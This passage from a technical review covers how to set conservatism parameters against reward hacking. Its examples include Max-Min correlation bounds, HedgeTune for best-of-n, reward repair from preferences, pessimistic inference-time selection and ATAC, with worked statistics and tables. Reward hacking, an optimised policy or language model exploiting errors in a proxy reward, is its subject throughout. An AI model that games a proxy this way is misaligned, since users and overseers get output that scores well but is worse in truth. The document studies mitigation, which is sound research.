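The next table repeats this for larger samples with the same estimate. The last two columns apply the lower end of the interval to Max-Min, using the m and D of the policy that smooths merging on the invented highway.

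| Labelled pairs | 95% interval for r | Penalty ratio at the lower end | Guaranteed gain at the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 2.39 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 1.56 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 1.40 | 0.32 |

If the engineer knew that r was exactly 0.6, the guaranteed gain would be 0.33. The first 500 labels therefore provide most of the benefit, and the next 4,500 add little.

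The lower end is the cautious choice because of how the worst-case gain changes with r. Its derivative is

$$m+\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$$

which is positive whenever m is positive. The lowest guarantee in the interval is then the one at its lower end. Liu and colleagues also propose an uncertainty set that contains every reward whose correlation lies between the two ends. For policies with positive m this gives the same result as using the lower end alone, and the optimum never has a negative m, so the upper end never matters. An engineer who needs only a lower limit can replace 1.96 with 1.645 and still have 95% confidence. With 50 pairs, this raises the limit from 0.39 to 0.42.

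A weak proxy needs a larger sample before the method can be used. If the estimated correlation is 0.2, the lower end of the two-sided interval stays below zero until the sample has 97 pairs. With fewer pairs, the labels do not show that the reward is a proxy as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, and the cautious decision is to keep the reference policy.

The argument for the lower end also assumes that training maximises the objective. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training failed to do this, and such failures probably do the most damage when r is small. An engineer who has only a small sample of true rewards can end up choosing r in that range.

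### Four ways the interval can mislead

Fisher's formula treats the pairs as independent draws, but successive states in one run are usually similar, so 500 pairs from a few runs contain much less information than 500 pairs from separate runs. As a rough correction, survey statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number taken from each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 50 pairs from each of ten runs and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the 500 pairs are equivalent to about 46 independent ones. The interval around 0.6 is then 0.38 to 0.76, instead of 0.54 to 0.65.

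Taking one pair from each run avoids this. If the engineer picks step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, the pairs are also exact draws from the occupancy measure, as the definition of r requires. Collecting 500 labels then takes 500 runs of the reference policy, but a simulator run usually costs much less than an expert's time.

The pairs must also come from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues mention active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the most informative cases to label, as a way to obtain true rewards. On the invented highway, such an algorithm might label free-flowing traffic, slow merging and blocked ramps equally often. The correlation in that sample would be −0.24, compared with 0.80 under the reference policy. Weighting each label by the reference policy's occupancy divided by the sampling probability corrects the estimate, if the engineer knows both.

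The formula also assumes that the two rewards are roughly normally distributed, but the errors that matter most are often rare and large. On the invented highway, the reference policy spends 1% of its time at a blocked ramp, the only situation where the two rewards differ. A random sample of 50 pairs contains no blocked ramp with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. The estimate is then exactly 1, Fisher's interval shrinks to a single point, and the penalty disappears. Another 31% of samples contain exactly one blocked ramp and give an estimate of about 0.67. So about nine times in ten, the engineer gets one of these two values, neither of which is near the correct 0.80. Even if 300 independent pairs included no blocked ramp, the engineer could rule out only that blocked ramps take up more than about 1% of the time.

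The fourth problem is that the labels may be proxies too. Random errors in the labels lower the measured correlation, which errs on the side of caution. If the variance of the errors is half that of the true reward, an actual correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.65. Errors that the labels share with the proxy raise the measured correlation. Suppose a response's quality and length vary independently, each with variance 1. The proxy rewards quality plus length, and the evaluator's score is quality plus half the length. The proxy's correlation with the evaluator's score is 0.95, but its correlation with quality is only 0.71.

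Treating correlations as angles, as described earlier, gives a safe correction. The proxy's correlation of 0.95 with the evaluator corresponds to an angle of 18.4°, and the evaluator's correlation of 0.89 with quality corresponds to 26.6°. The angle between proxy and quality cannot exceed their sum, 45°, so the correlation r between proxy and quality is at least cos 45° = 0.71, which is the actual value here. But to apply this correction, an engineer needs to know how well the evaluator correlates with quality, and measuring that takes some labels of higher quality than the evaluator's.

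People may be unable to provide labels in the required form. A doctor, for example, can compare two courses of treatment more easily than put a number on a single insulin dose. Comparisons between short segments of behaviour are also an imperfect measure of reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites findings by Knox and colleagues that people's preferences between such segments depend more on how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour than on the sum of its rewards.

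### Finding where selection stops helping

An engineer can also skip r and use the labels to find out directly how much optimisation is too much. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this for best-of-n sampling, where n is effectively a conservatism parameter. With n = 1 the system returns an ordinary response from the reference model, and a larger n means more trust in the proxy. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, works as follows:

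1. Collect responses from the reference model and obtain a proxy score and a true score for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For a trial value of n, estimate how the average true reward changes as n increases.
4. Adjust n until this slope is zero, and round to a whole number.

The slope is easy to calculate because the percentile of the best of n responses has the density $n u^{n-1}$. Let R(u) be the average true reward of responses at percentile u. The true return for a given n is the average of R(u) under that density, and setting its derivative to zero gives

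$$\int_0^1 R(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

Khalaf and colleagues use an example in which R(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the true reward peaks at the 92nd percentile of the proxy and falls to zero at the top. The integral then has a closed form, and the root is √(12 × 13) ≈ 12.5.

| n | 1 | 4 | 12 | 80 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

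Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold, because optimising past it lowers the true return. Under the stricter definition, which compares the result with the reference policy, reward hacking begins only when n exceeds 156.

### Does the true return have only one peak?

The search relies on Theorem 1 of Khalaf and colleagues, which states that as optimisation increases, the true return either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point. The theorem requires a bounded true reward and a selection method that steadily shifts probability towards higher proxy scores, as best-of-n does.

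These conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its proxy percentile is below 50 or between 99 and 99.9, and 0 otherwise. The true return of best-of-n is then $0.5^n+0.999^n-0.99^n$. It starts at 0.51 for n = 1, falls to 0.07 at n = 6, rises to 0.70 at n = 255 and then falls towards zero. A search that starts from small n would stop at the first turning point, n = 6, which is the worst setting between 1 and 255. The proof wrongly applies a classical theorem about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if R(u) rises to a single peak and then falls.

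Even if the true return has only one turning point, that point may be a minimum. Khalaf and colleagues' theory includes this case, which they call "reward grokking", and they observed it in some of their experiments, where the true return stayed flat or fell at first and rose only when n was large. An engineer should therefore compare the true return at the root with the returns at n = 1 and at the largest feasible n.

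Khalaf and colleagues also tune soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n responses at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda\tilde R}$. At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed n, raising λ increases the true return as long as the proxy and the true reward have a positive covariance among the n candidates, measured with the current selection probabilities and averaged over many sets of candidates. (The main text of the paper prints a covariance over all selected responses, while its appendix derives this version.)

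The same principle explains the best KL coefficient in the example with three answers. The true return peaked at β = 1.24, where the policy gives the worthless answers a and c equally often and the covariance between the two rewards is zero. The best stopping point depends on how the two rewards are related under the optimised policy, whereas r measures their correlation before optimisation.

### How many labels HedgeTune needs

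HedgeTune can evaluate every value of n with one labelled sample, because changing n only reweights the same responses. The labels become less informative as the weights become more uneven. M labelled responses from the reference policy are roughly as informative about another policy as M/(1 + D²) labelled responses from that policy. For best-of-n, 1 + D² equals n²/(2n − 1), so 500 such responses are equivalent to about 80 at n = 12 but only 10 at n = 100. Labelling more of the responses with high proxy scores, and adjusting the weights to correct for the oversampling, would make the estimates more precise.

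The experiments do not test how well HedgeTune works with few true-reward labels. In the more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues followed the design of Coste and colleagues, using a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. They had its scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all. The proxies were small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with or without 25% of the preference labels reversed.

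Where the true return rose and then fell, tuning n found the peak, and tuning λ kept the true return close to that peak even for large n. Reward hacking was more visible with noisy labels and with less training data. Some proxies were misleading from the start, and for these the best setting was n = 1 or λ = 0.

In a second experiment with 60,000 summaries of one online post, the researchers reversed the relation between proxy and true reward at the top of the scale. When they reversed it for only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. However, the soft version is harder to tune, because their theorem does not cover it and simple estimates of its slope were numerically unstable.

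A related method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of responses at random and returns the best. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score. An engineer could therefore use it to preview the effect of many KL coefficients without training a model for each. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends HedgeTune to fit several weights at once from a small number of true scores.

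### Softer selection in robot control

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A neural network proposed up to 75 short movement sequences from camera images and a written instruction. A second simulator, the verifier, predicted the outcome of each proposal and scored it, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The researchers introduced three kinds of error into the verifier: it misjudged object positions by about 10 centimetres in each direction, or simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

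With no selection, the robot completed the task without breaking a safety constraint 43.8% of the time and broke one 10.3% of the time. With an accurate verifier and 75 proposals, these figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. The next table shows the results with the faulty verifiers, also with 75 proposals. A higher sharpness setting means more trust in the verifier's scores.

| Error in the verifier | Best-of-75: safe completion / violations | Soft selection: safe completion / violations | Sharpness |
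|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% | 8 |

The researchers tried settings of 0.5, 2, 8 and 16, and none was best on both measures under every kind of error. At 0.5, selection was so soft that most of the benefit disappeared under the two errors in the arm's movement. An engineer would therefore need to know what kind of error the verifier makes, or have enough true outcomes to choose a setting for each robot.

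The improvements in the table are also uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the difference between two completion rates has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, and the largest improvement is 4.4 points. The researchers chose the favourable settings in the table using the same episodes, which makes soft selection look somewhat better than it would in new ones.

Khattar and colleagues also used accurate scores to refit the weights on safety and progress. For the two errors in the arm's movement, they fitted the weights on three tasks and tested them on the other 57. When the arm was too strong in the verifier, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% and violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. When it was too weak, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. The new weights also changed the sharpness of selection, so the change in their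 relative size may not be the only cause of these results.

For errors in object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero. Safe completion rose by 2.2 points, but violations also rose, even though the researchers fitted and tested the weights on the same tasks. They chose the weights to maximise an accurate score over the next five control steps, averaged over safety and progress. That score is only a proxy for finishing a whole task safely, and improving it did not reliably improve the outcome.

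### Why tuning on the final true return flatters a method

Laidlaw and colleagues chose ORPO's penalty weight by final true return. This is a legitimate way to find out what a method can achieve at its best setting, but it overstates the result that an engineer without the true reward should expect.

Chance is one reason the highest measured return can overstate the true return. If nine settings are equally good and their measured returns differ only by random error, the highest will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true return. Measuring the selected setting again in new runs removes this bias.

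The more serious reason is that the result at the best setting doesn't show how the method performs at the others. ORPO's median true return in the traffic simulator ranged from −1.15 to −59.11 thousand, depending on the weight. A method that works at only one of seven weights can have the same best result as one that works at all seven, but an engineer who has to guess the weight would much prefer the second.

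Liu and colleagues' results show the size of the effect. In the glucose environment, they chose r = 0.9 by estimated worst-case return, and the true return was −48.2 thousand. Choosing by true return would have selected r = 0.8, with −33.3 thousand, and increased the improvement over the reference policy by almost half. In the tomato environment, they report r = 0.4, although six other values had better worst-case returns over visited pairs. Of the nine values, r = 0.4 had the highest true return, but they may have preferred it because its policy spent the least time in unvisited pairs.

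### Buying comparisons instead of a setting

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* uses true-reward information to change the proxy itself. Its method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), trains a policy on the current proxy, runs it alongside the reference policy, and collects preferences between pairs of runs. It then uses these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, and repeats the process. The training discourages any correction where the original proxy ranked two runs correctly. If the ranking was wrong, the training favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising the reward for the better one.

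The paper separates the information PBRR receives from the information used to judge it. PBRR receives only comparisons, which the researchers simulated from the true reward. A policy trained directly on the true reward serves only as an upper bound. The penalty-based competitor has an advantage because it uses the divergences that performed best among those Laidlaw and colleagues proposed.

The paper also examines results after every round of comparisons, not only the best round. Several competing methods eventually matched PBRR, but their true returns rose and fell as they received more comparisons. The paper calls such methods "impractical without ground-truth evaluation", because an engineer would not know which round to stop at. PBRR was more stable in three of the four environments, although this conclusion is based on only three random seeds.

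According to one theorem, PBRR's policy does at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds, so an engineer could tell when to stop without measuring the true reward. But the theorem assumes error-free preferences based on how far each run falls short of optimal behaviour, while the experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward. In the glucose simulator, longer training on the repaired reward also eventually lowered the true return, so an engineer would still need some true outcomes to decide how long to train.

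### Comparing the costs

Liu and colleagues' sweep over r produced 45 Max-Min policies per environment, five for each of nine values. To choose among them by true return, an engineer would have to score all of them. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two policies' returns, with 80% probability, takes about 63 independent runs of each policy. For the 45 policies and the reference policy, that is 2,898 runs. A traffic run lasts 300 steps, so an expert who had to rate every step would give about 870,000 ratings. An expert who could judge a whole run at once, for example from the recorded commute times, would give only 2,898.

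Estimating r takes perhaps 500 ratings of single state-action pairs, and the engineer then trains five policies instead of 45. The estimate remains valid for every policy trained later, until the proxy or the reference policy changes.

However, the two purchases provide different information. A sample from the reference policy contains few or no examples of the situations that a new policy will bring about. By the formula M/(1 + D²), 500 such labels have an effective sample size of about 300 for judging the policy that smooths merging, but only 20 for the policy that blocks ramps. Scoring the finished policy can also reveal that training has failed, which estimating r cannot do.

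An engineer with a limited budget can divide it between labels and scored runs. The engineer uses about 500 labels to estimate a lower limit for r, trains with that value, and then scores 63 runs each of the new policy and the reference policy to test whether the true return has improved. This takes 126 scored runs instead of 2,898. If the test fails, the engineer can return to the reference policy. Each further attempt should be tested on new runs, because repeated selection on the same runs would bring back the bias of choosing the luckiest result.

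## Setting the parameter without access to the true reward

When no expert can rate the reference policy's behaviour and the true outcomes arrive too late or not at all, the engineer has to set the conservatism parameter using only the proxy, the reference policy and some assumptions. Liu and colleagues admit that there is currently no principled way to choose r in this situation. In their experiments, they selected r by worst-case return. They recommend starting with a moderate value and suggest a regret-based rule as future work. Other researchers derive the setting from a bound on the proxy's error, or design methods in which a poor setting does little harm.

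### Choosing r by worst-case return

Liu and colleagues trained policies at several values of r, estimated each policy's worst-case return, and kept the value of r with the highest estimate. They report r = 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both tomato and the chatbot.

The full sweeps show how well worst-case return identifies good settings. The table ranks the nine values of r in each environment by the Max-Min policy's worst-case return, where 1 is the best.

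| Environment | Values of r that beat the reference in true return | Their ranks by worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 2 |
| Pandemic | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 4, 2 |
| Glucose | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Tomato | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1, 2, 7, 3, 4 |

The top-ranked setting beat the reference policy in all four environments, even though the ranking did not use the true reward. But the same rule fails for the ORPO policies in these sweeps. In traffic, only two of ORPO's nine settings did worse than the reference policy, and those two have the best worst-case returns. (This treats the scores at 0.1 and 0.2 as negative, since a worst-case return cannot exceed r times the proxy gain.) In glucose and tomato, the rule would also select a policy that does worse than the reference, and in pandemic it would select one that only equals it.

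The difference probably arises because the discriminator received less training in the ORPO runs. If the same discriminator guides training and scores the policy, a policy that exploits its errors will also score too well. Training a new discriminator on new runs before comparing the policies could reduce this risk.

### Why the rule would fail with perfect training

The rule scores each policy at the value of r used to train it. For a fixed policy with a positive proxy gain m, the worst-case return rises with r, so the test is easier for a policy trained at 0.7 than for one trained at 0.4.

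With perfect training, this would make the rule useless. For any r, the best policy's worst-case return is at least zero because the reference policy scores zero, so the best policy's m cannot be negative. At a higher r, the same policy scores at least as well, and the best policy for that higher r scores at least as well as it does. The best achievable score therefore never falls as r rises, so the rule can always select the highest r on the engineer's list.

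In the example with three answers, a list that ends at 0.9 selects the mixed policy, with a score of 0.99. Adding 0.95 to the list raises the top score to 1.34 and selects the policy that always gives the worthless answer c. The rule gave useful results in Liu and colleagues' experiments because their training fell short of the optimum by very different amounts, with scores in traffic, for example, ranging from −268 to −49,400. The rule detected training that had failed badly, but it did not show how far the proxy could be trusted.

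Scoring every policy at the same r removes the unfair advantage. In the earlier table of tomato policies, the policies trained at r = 0.4 and r = 0.7 look almost equal when each is scored at its own r, but the first scores clearly better when both are scored at 0.4 or both at 0.7. This ranking matches their true returns, which are 8.24 for the first policy and 0.16 for the second.

However, the engineer must now choose the r for the test. With a test r of 0.1 or 0.4, the policy trained at r = 0.1 scores best of the four that Liu and colleagues compared, but its true return is only 0.13. Adding the reference policy to the candidates doesn't help either. It scores zero at every r, which is better than any trained Max-Min policy, so the engineer would always keep it and give up the improvements that some settings produced.

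Engineers can also compare finished policies by averaging their returns over many possible rewards. For each of several values of r, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets of feature weights that satisfied the correlation condition and calculated the mean and variance of each policy's return. In the traffic and pandemic environments, Max-Min had the highest mean and the lowest variance over a wide range of r. They used this test to compare methods rather than to select r, and it relied on a feature set that included the true reward's features, which an engineer may not know.

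### The choice of 0.4 in the tomato environment

Time spent in unvisited state-action pairs could justify Liu and colleagues' choice of 0.4 for tomato, despite its poor rank by worst-case return. The policy trained at 0.2 scored −0.72, compared with −1.37 at 0.4, but it spent 0.218% of its time in such pairs and the one trained at 0.4 only 0.00101%, so a sufficiently low reward there could reverse the order. With $R_{\min}$ as the lowest possible reward, the totals are equal when

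$$-1.37+0.0000101\,R_{\min}=-0.72+0.00218\,R_{\min}$$

which gives $R_{\min}$ ≈ −300. The choice of 0.4 is therefore correct only if an unvisited situation could be more than 300 standard deviations worse than the reference policy's average.

That seems far too low for this environment. The true reward counts watered plants, so it cannot fall below zero. Zero is about 12 units below the reference policy's average, based on a comparison of the published raw and normalised returns. An engineer who knew that nothing could be worse than no watered plants would choose 0.2. That setting gives a true return of 7.79, which is a little lower than the 8.24 at 0.4 but well above the reference policy's 5.96.

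### Starting from a moderate value

Liu and colleagues also suggest starting with a moderate r when nothing is known about the correlation. They base this advice on policies trained at different values of r and scored at several others. In the traffic and tomato environments, training with r at about 0.3 to 0.4 gave good worst-case returns over a wide range of test values.

The advice fails in the pandemic and glucose environments, which were not part of that comparison, because only values of 0.7 and above beat the reference policy there. Across the four environments, 0.3 and 0.4 succeeded no more often than 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.5, the middle of the scale, succeeded only once.

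The sweeps therefore give no reason to prefer a moderate r to a high one in a new environment. A recommended starting value is also of limited use without a way to tell whether to raise or lower r from there. In theory a low r is safer, so the advice to avoid low values reflects how badly training went at those values, and better training could change it.

### Minimising regret over r

If an engineer knows only that r lies in some range, maximising the worst-case return over that range is equivalent to using the lowest value of r. If the range starts at zero, no policy can have a higher guaranteed return than the reference policy, so this approach gives no reason to depart from it.

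Liu and colleagues propose minimising *regret* instead. A policy's regret at a given r is the difference between the highest worst-case return that any policy could achieve at that r and its own:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,r)=\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)$$

Here $J_r$ is the Max-Min objective for correlation r. The engineer then selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the range. This *minimax-regret* rule penalises a policy for poor performance at a low r only to the extent that another policy would have done better there. It also penalises excessive caution at a high r.

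In the example with three answers, let r be anywhere from 0 to 1 and let p be the probability of answer c. The best policy never gives answer a, and its p is at least 1/3. Its largest regret then occurs at one end of the range:

- At r = 0, the highest possible worst-case return is 0, and the policy's regret is $\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$ = 3.20(p − 1/3).
- At r = 1, the highest possible return is 2.11, from always answering c, and the policy's regret is 2.11 − m = 1.51(1 − p).

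Increasing p raises the regret at r = 0 and lowers it at r = 1, so the best compromise is p = 0.55, where the two are equal. The policy then gives answer b 45% of the time and answer c 55%, and its regret is at most 0.68 standard deviations of the true reward. Its true return is 0.45, above the reference policy's 0.40 but well below the 0.67 of the Max-Min policy at the actual correlation of 0.49.

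The result depends heavily on the assumed range. Each range in the table contains the actual correlation.

| Range of r | Probability of c | Largest regret | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 33% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0 to 0.95 | 41% | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 0 to 1 | 55% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 to 1 | 61% | 0.59 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the rule produces reward hacking even though the range is correct. Excluding correlations below 0.45 lowers the regret for trusting the proxy too much but not the regret for trusting it too little, so the compromise moves towards c. Max-Min with r = 0.45, the lower end of the same range, would still choose the mixed policy, whose true return is 0.67. Minimising regret therefore no longer guarantees that a correct range leads to a policy at least as good as the reference. An engineer who uses it needs reliable upper and lower limits on r.

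Calculating regret also requires the best achievable return at each r, which Liu and colleagues' training did not find. They propose the rule without testing it, but their published scores allow a rough check. Among their four tomato policies, the one trained at 0.1 has the smallest maximum regret, 0.22, compared with 0.32 for the one trained at 0.4. The rule would therefore select the 0.1 policy, with a true return of 0.13, over the 0.4 policy, with a true return of 8.24, unless $R_{\min}$ is below about −37. In traffic, the rule would select the policy trained at 0.3, which has the best score at every tested r. Its true return is higher than the reference policy's.

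### What minimax-regret training has shown elsewhere

Liu and colleagues support their proposal with work on a related problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that learn to pursue the wrong goal because it coincides with the right one in most training situations. In the paper's example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A program that always sends the mouse to that corner scores almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese, but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

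Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes and returns lie between 0 and 1. Always running to the corner then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, and ordinary training may never remove such a small loss. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes after training, and ignoring it lowers the return by more than 0.5 each time, the average loss is more than 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within a small margin of the highest average training return can fail in this way.

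Minimax-regret training uses an adversary that selects the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If a policy ignores the cheese, the adversary soon gives it many mazes with cheese outside the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest average regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best for every mixture of mazes, including the one it encounters after training. In their gridworld experiments, policies trained with existing regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than policies trained on randomly drawn mazes. However, the regret-based methods did not always find a minimax-regret policy, and the policies they produced sometimes still pursued the wrong goal.

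Two differences limit what these results imply for r. The adversary in the mazes measures regret with the true reward, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume is reliable in the unusual mazes. In Liu and colleagues' proposal, nobody observes the true reward, and regret compares two guarantees that both depend on an assumed correlation.

The policy in the theorem can also observe which maze it is in, so a single policy can search each maze differently and have zero regret in all of them. A policy cannot observe the correlation r between its proxy and the true reward, so it has to behave the same way whatever r is. This is why the smallest achievable regret in the example with three answers is 0.68 rather than zero.

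### Setting the parameter from an error bound

An engineer who cannot obtain new true rewards may still have some idea of how large a reward model's errors are. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use that estimate to set a penalty weight for a language model that answers one prompt at a time. The paper's method, InferenceTimePessimism, leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts how the system selects among the model's responses.

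The calculation needs two quantities. One is ε, the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. The other is *coverage*, written C, which measures how far a desirable policy π* is from the reference model:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=1+D^2$$

If π* always gives a response that the reference model gives 4% of the time, C is 1/0.04 = 25. A larger C means the reference model produces the desirable responses less often.

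The method maximises the proxy return minus a penalty of βD²/2, so a larger β means more caution. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that rises in a straight line with the score:

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left(0,\;\frac{\tilde R(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and responses that score below λ never appear.

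The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again limits the damage from errors. For any policy with coverage C, the proxy and true returns differ by at most ε√C. The following steps then limit how far the new policy's true return can fall below that of π*:

1. The proxy may understate the return of π* by up to ε√C.
2. The new policy has the highest penalised proxy return, so its proxy return minus its penalty is at least as high as that of π*. The penalty for π* adds at most βC/2 to the possible shortfall.
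3. The proxy may overstate the new policy's return by up to ε√C′, where C′ is that policy's own coverage. Its penalty offsets this by βC′/2. The difference ε√C′ − βC′/2 is never more than ε²/(2β), whatever C′ is.

Adding these amounts gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C}+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

Theorem 4.1 of Huang and colleagues has the same three terms without exact constants, because it also allows for the approximations in their sampling procedure. The middle term is the loss from caution, which is large when good responses are rare, and the last is the loss from trusting a faulty score. These two terms are equal at β = ε/√C, where the whole bound is 2ε√C.

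The table uses rewards between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.02 and C = 25.

| β | Cost of caution | Cost of trust | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.605 |
| 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.225 |
| 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.04 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.605 |

Setting β too high or too low by a factor of two raises the bound by an eighth, while an error of a factor of ten triples it, so rough estimates of ε and C are enough. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method with access only to the reference model and the reward model can guarantee a shortfall smaller than ε√C/4 in every case. A better rule for setting β could therefore improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

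### What the engineer still has to know

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities may be unknown. A developer who trained the reward model on ratings can estimate ε from ratings held back during training. This requires no new labels, but it measures the error relative to the raters, who may share the reward model's biases.

Coverage is partly a choice, because the bound holds for every possible π* at once and the engineer can choose how unusual the comparison policy is. Setting C to 25 gives the smallest guaranteed shortfall relative to policies with that coverage. Policies with a larger C may be better, but aiming for them requires a smaller β, which increases exposure to errors in the reward model.

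The guarantee also does not rule out reward hacking. Setting C = 1 in the formula compares the new policy with the reference model, and with ε = 0.02 and β = 0.004, the new policy could be worse by up to 0.02 + 0.002 + 0.05 = 0.072. The method limits how much worse reward hacking can make the policy, whereas ORPO and Max-Min rule out reward hacking if r is not overstated.

In the example with three answers, ε is 0.63, and the policy that always gives the good answer has a coverage of 2.5. The recommended β is 0.4, and the resulting policy has a true return of 0.60, compared with the reference policy's 0.40. The best β, 0.6, would give 0.67, and reward hacking begins only when β is below 0.2. The recommendation works well here even though the bound, 2.0, is larger than the range of the true reward and so guarantees nothing.

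### Separating caution from computing time

In best-of-n sampling, the number of responses, n, controls both how likely the system is to find a good response and how strongly it selects for errors in the score. Huang and colleagues' method controls caution with β instead, and chooses n according to the available computing time. It draws responses from the reference model to estimate λ, then accepts responses at random with probabilities proportional to the factor in the formula for $\pi_\beta$. Once n is large enough, drawing more responses never invalidates the bound.

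If the highest score is 1 and β is 0.1, the method needs on the order of ten responses, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling the KL-penalised policy in the same way could take about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, responses.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, harder mathematics problems and science questions, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. Using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 responses per question, the method had higher average accuracy than best-of-n in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gain was on school mathematics with the smallest reward model, where the method raised accuracy by 0.9% relative to the reference model, while best-of-n lowered it by 5.6%.

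The researchers found the best β for each combination by measuring accuracy, so these results do not show whether an engineer could calculate a good value from estimates of ε and C. Huang and colleagues report that strong performance depends on tuning β.

### Methods that stay safe over a range of settings

Choosing the parameter would be less urgent if a method did no harm at any setting. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) call choosing settings from recorded data alone a difficult open question. They therefore designed a method that learns from recorded data and aims for a policy at least as good as the *behaviour policy*, which collected the data, over a wide range of settings.

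Their method, ATAC, trains a policy against a *critic*, a network that estimates the future reward of each action. The critic is trained to rate the new policy as worse than the recorded behaviour while still agreeing with the recorded rewards and transitions. A coefficient β sets the penalty for disagreeing with the data. A larger β therefore means less pessimism, the opposite of its meaning in Huang and colleagues' method. At β = 0, the recorded rewards have no effect on the critic, and the new policy roughly imitates the recorded behaviour.

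With unlimited data, the guarantee holds for every β ≥ 0. The correct estimates agree perfectly with the data, so they incur no penalty at any β and the critic can always choose them. The critic selects the estimates least favourable to the new policy, so the gain it predicts over the behaviour policy can't exceed the actual gain. The behaviour policy's own predicted gain is exactly zero, because the critic compares that policy with itself. The highest predicted gain is therefore at least zero, and the policy that achieves it has an actual gain at least as large.

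This argument depends on comparing gains. Suppose the behaviour policy has a true return of 10 and another policy has 8. A method that makes a separate cautious estimate for each might estimate 5 and 7 respectively, and choose the worse policy. ATAC would predict a gain of −2 or less for the other policy, so it would keep the behaviour policy.

With a finite dataset of N records, the possible loss relative to the behaviour policy contains a term proportional to β/N. The method remains safe in the limit as long as β grows more slowly than N. To compete with the best policy that the data cover, Cheng and colleagues recommend increasing β in proportion to $N^{2/3}$, so β should be four times as large when there is eight times as much data.

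Cheng and colleagues tested a range of β values on datasets for a simulated one-legged robot. ATAC improved on the behaviour policy at almost every β except very large ones. On one dataset, it did so from 0.01 to 10, while a version with separate cautious estimates did so only in a narrow range. They therefore suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it gradually while testing the policy in the real environment. These tests need true outcomes, but the policies tested should perform no worse than the existing one.

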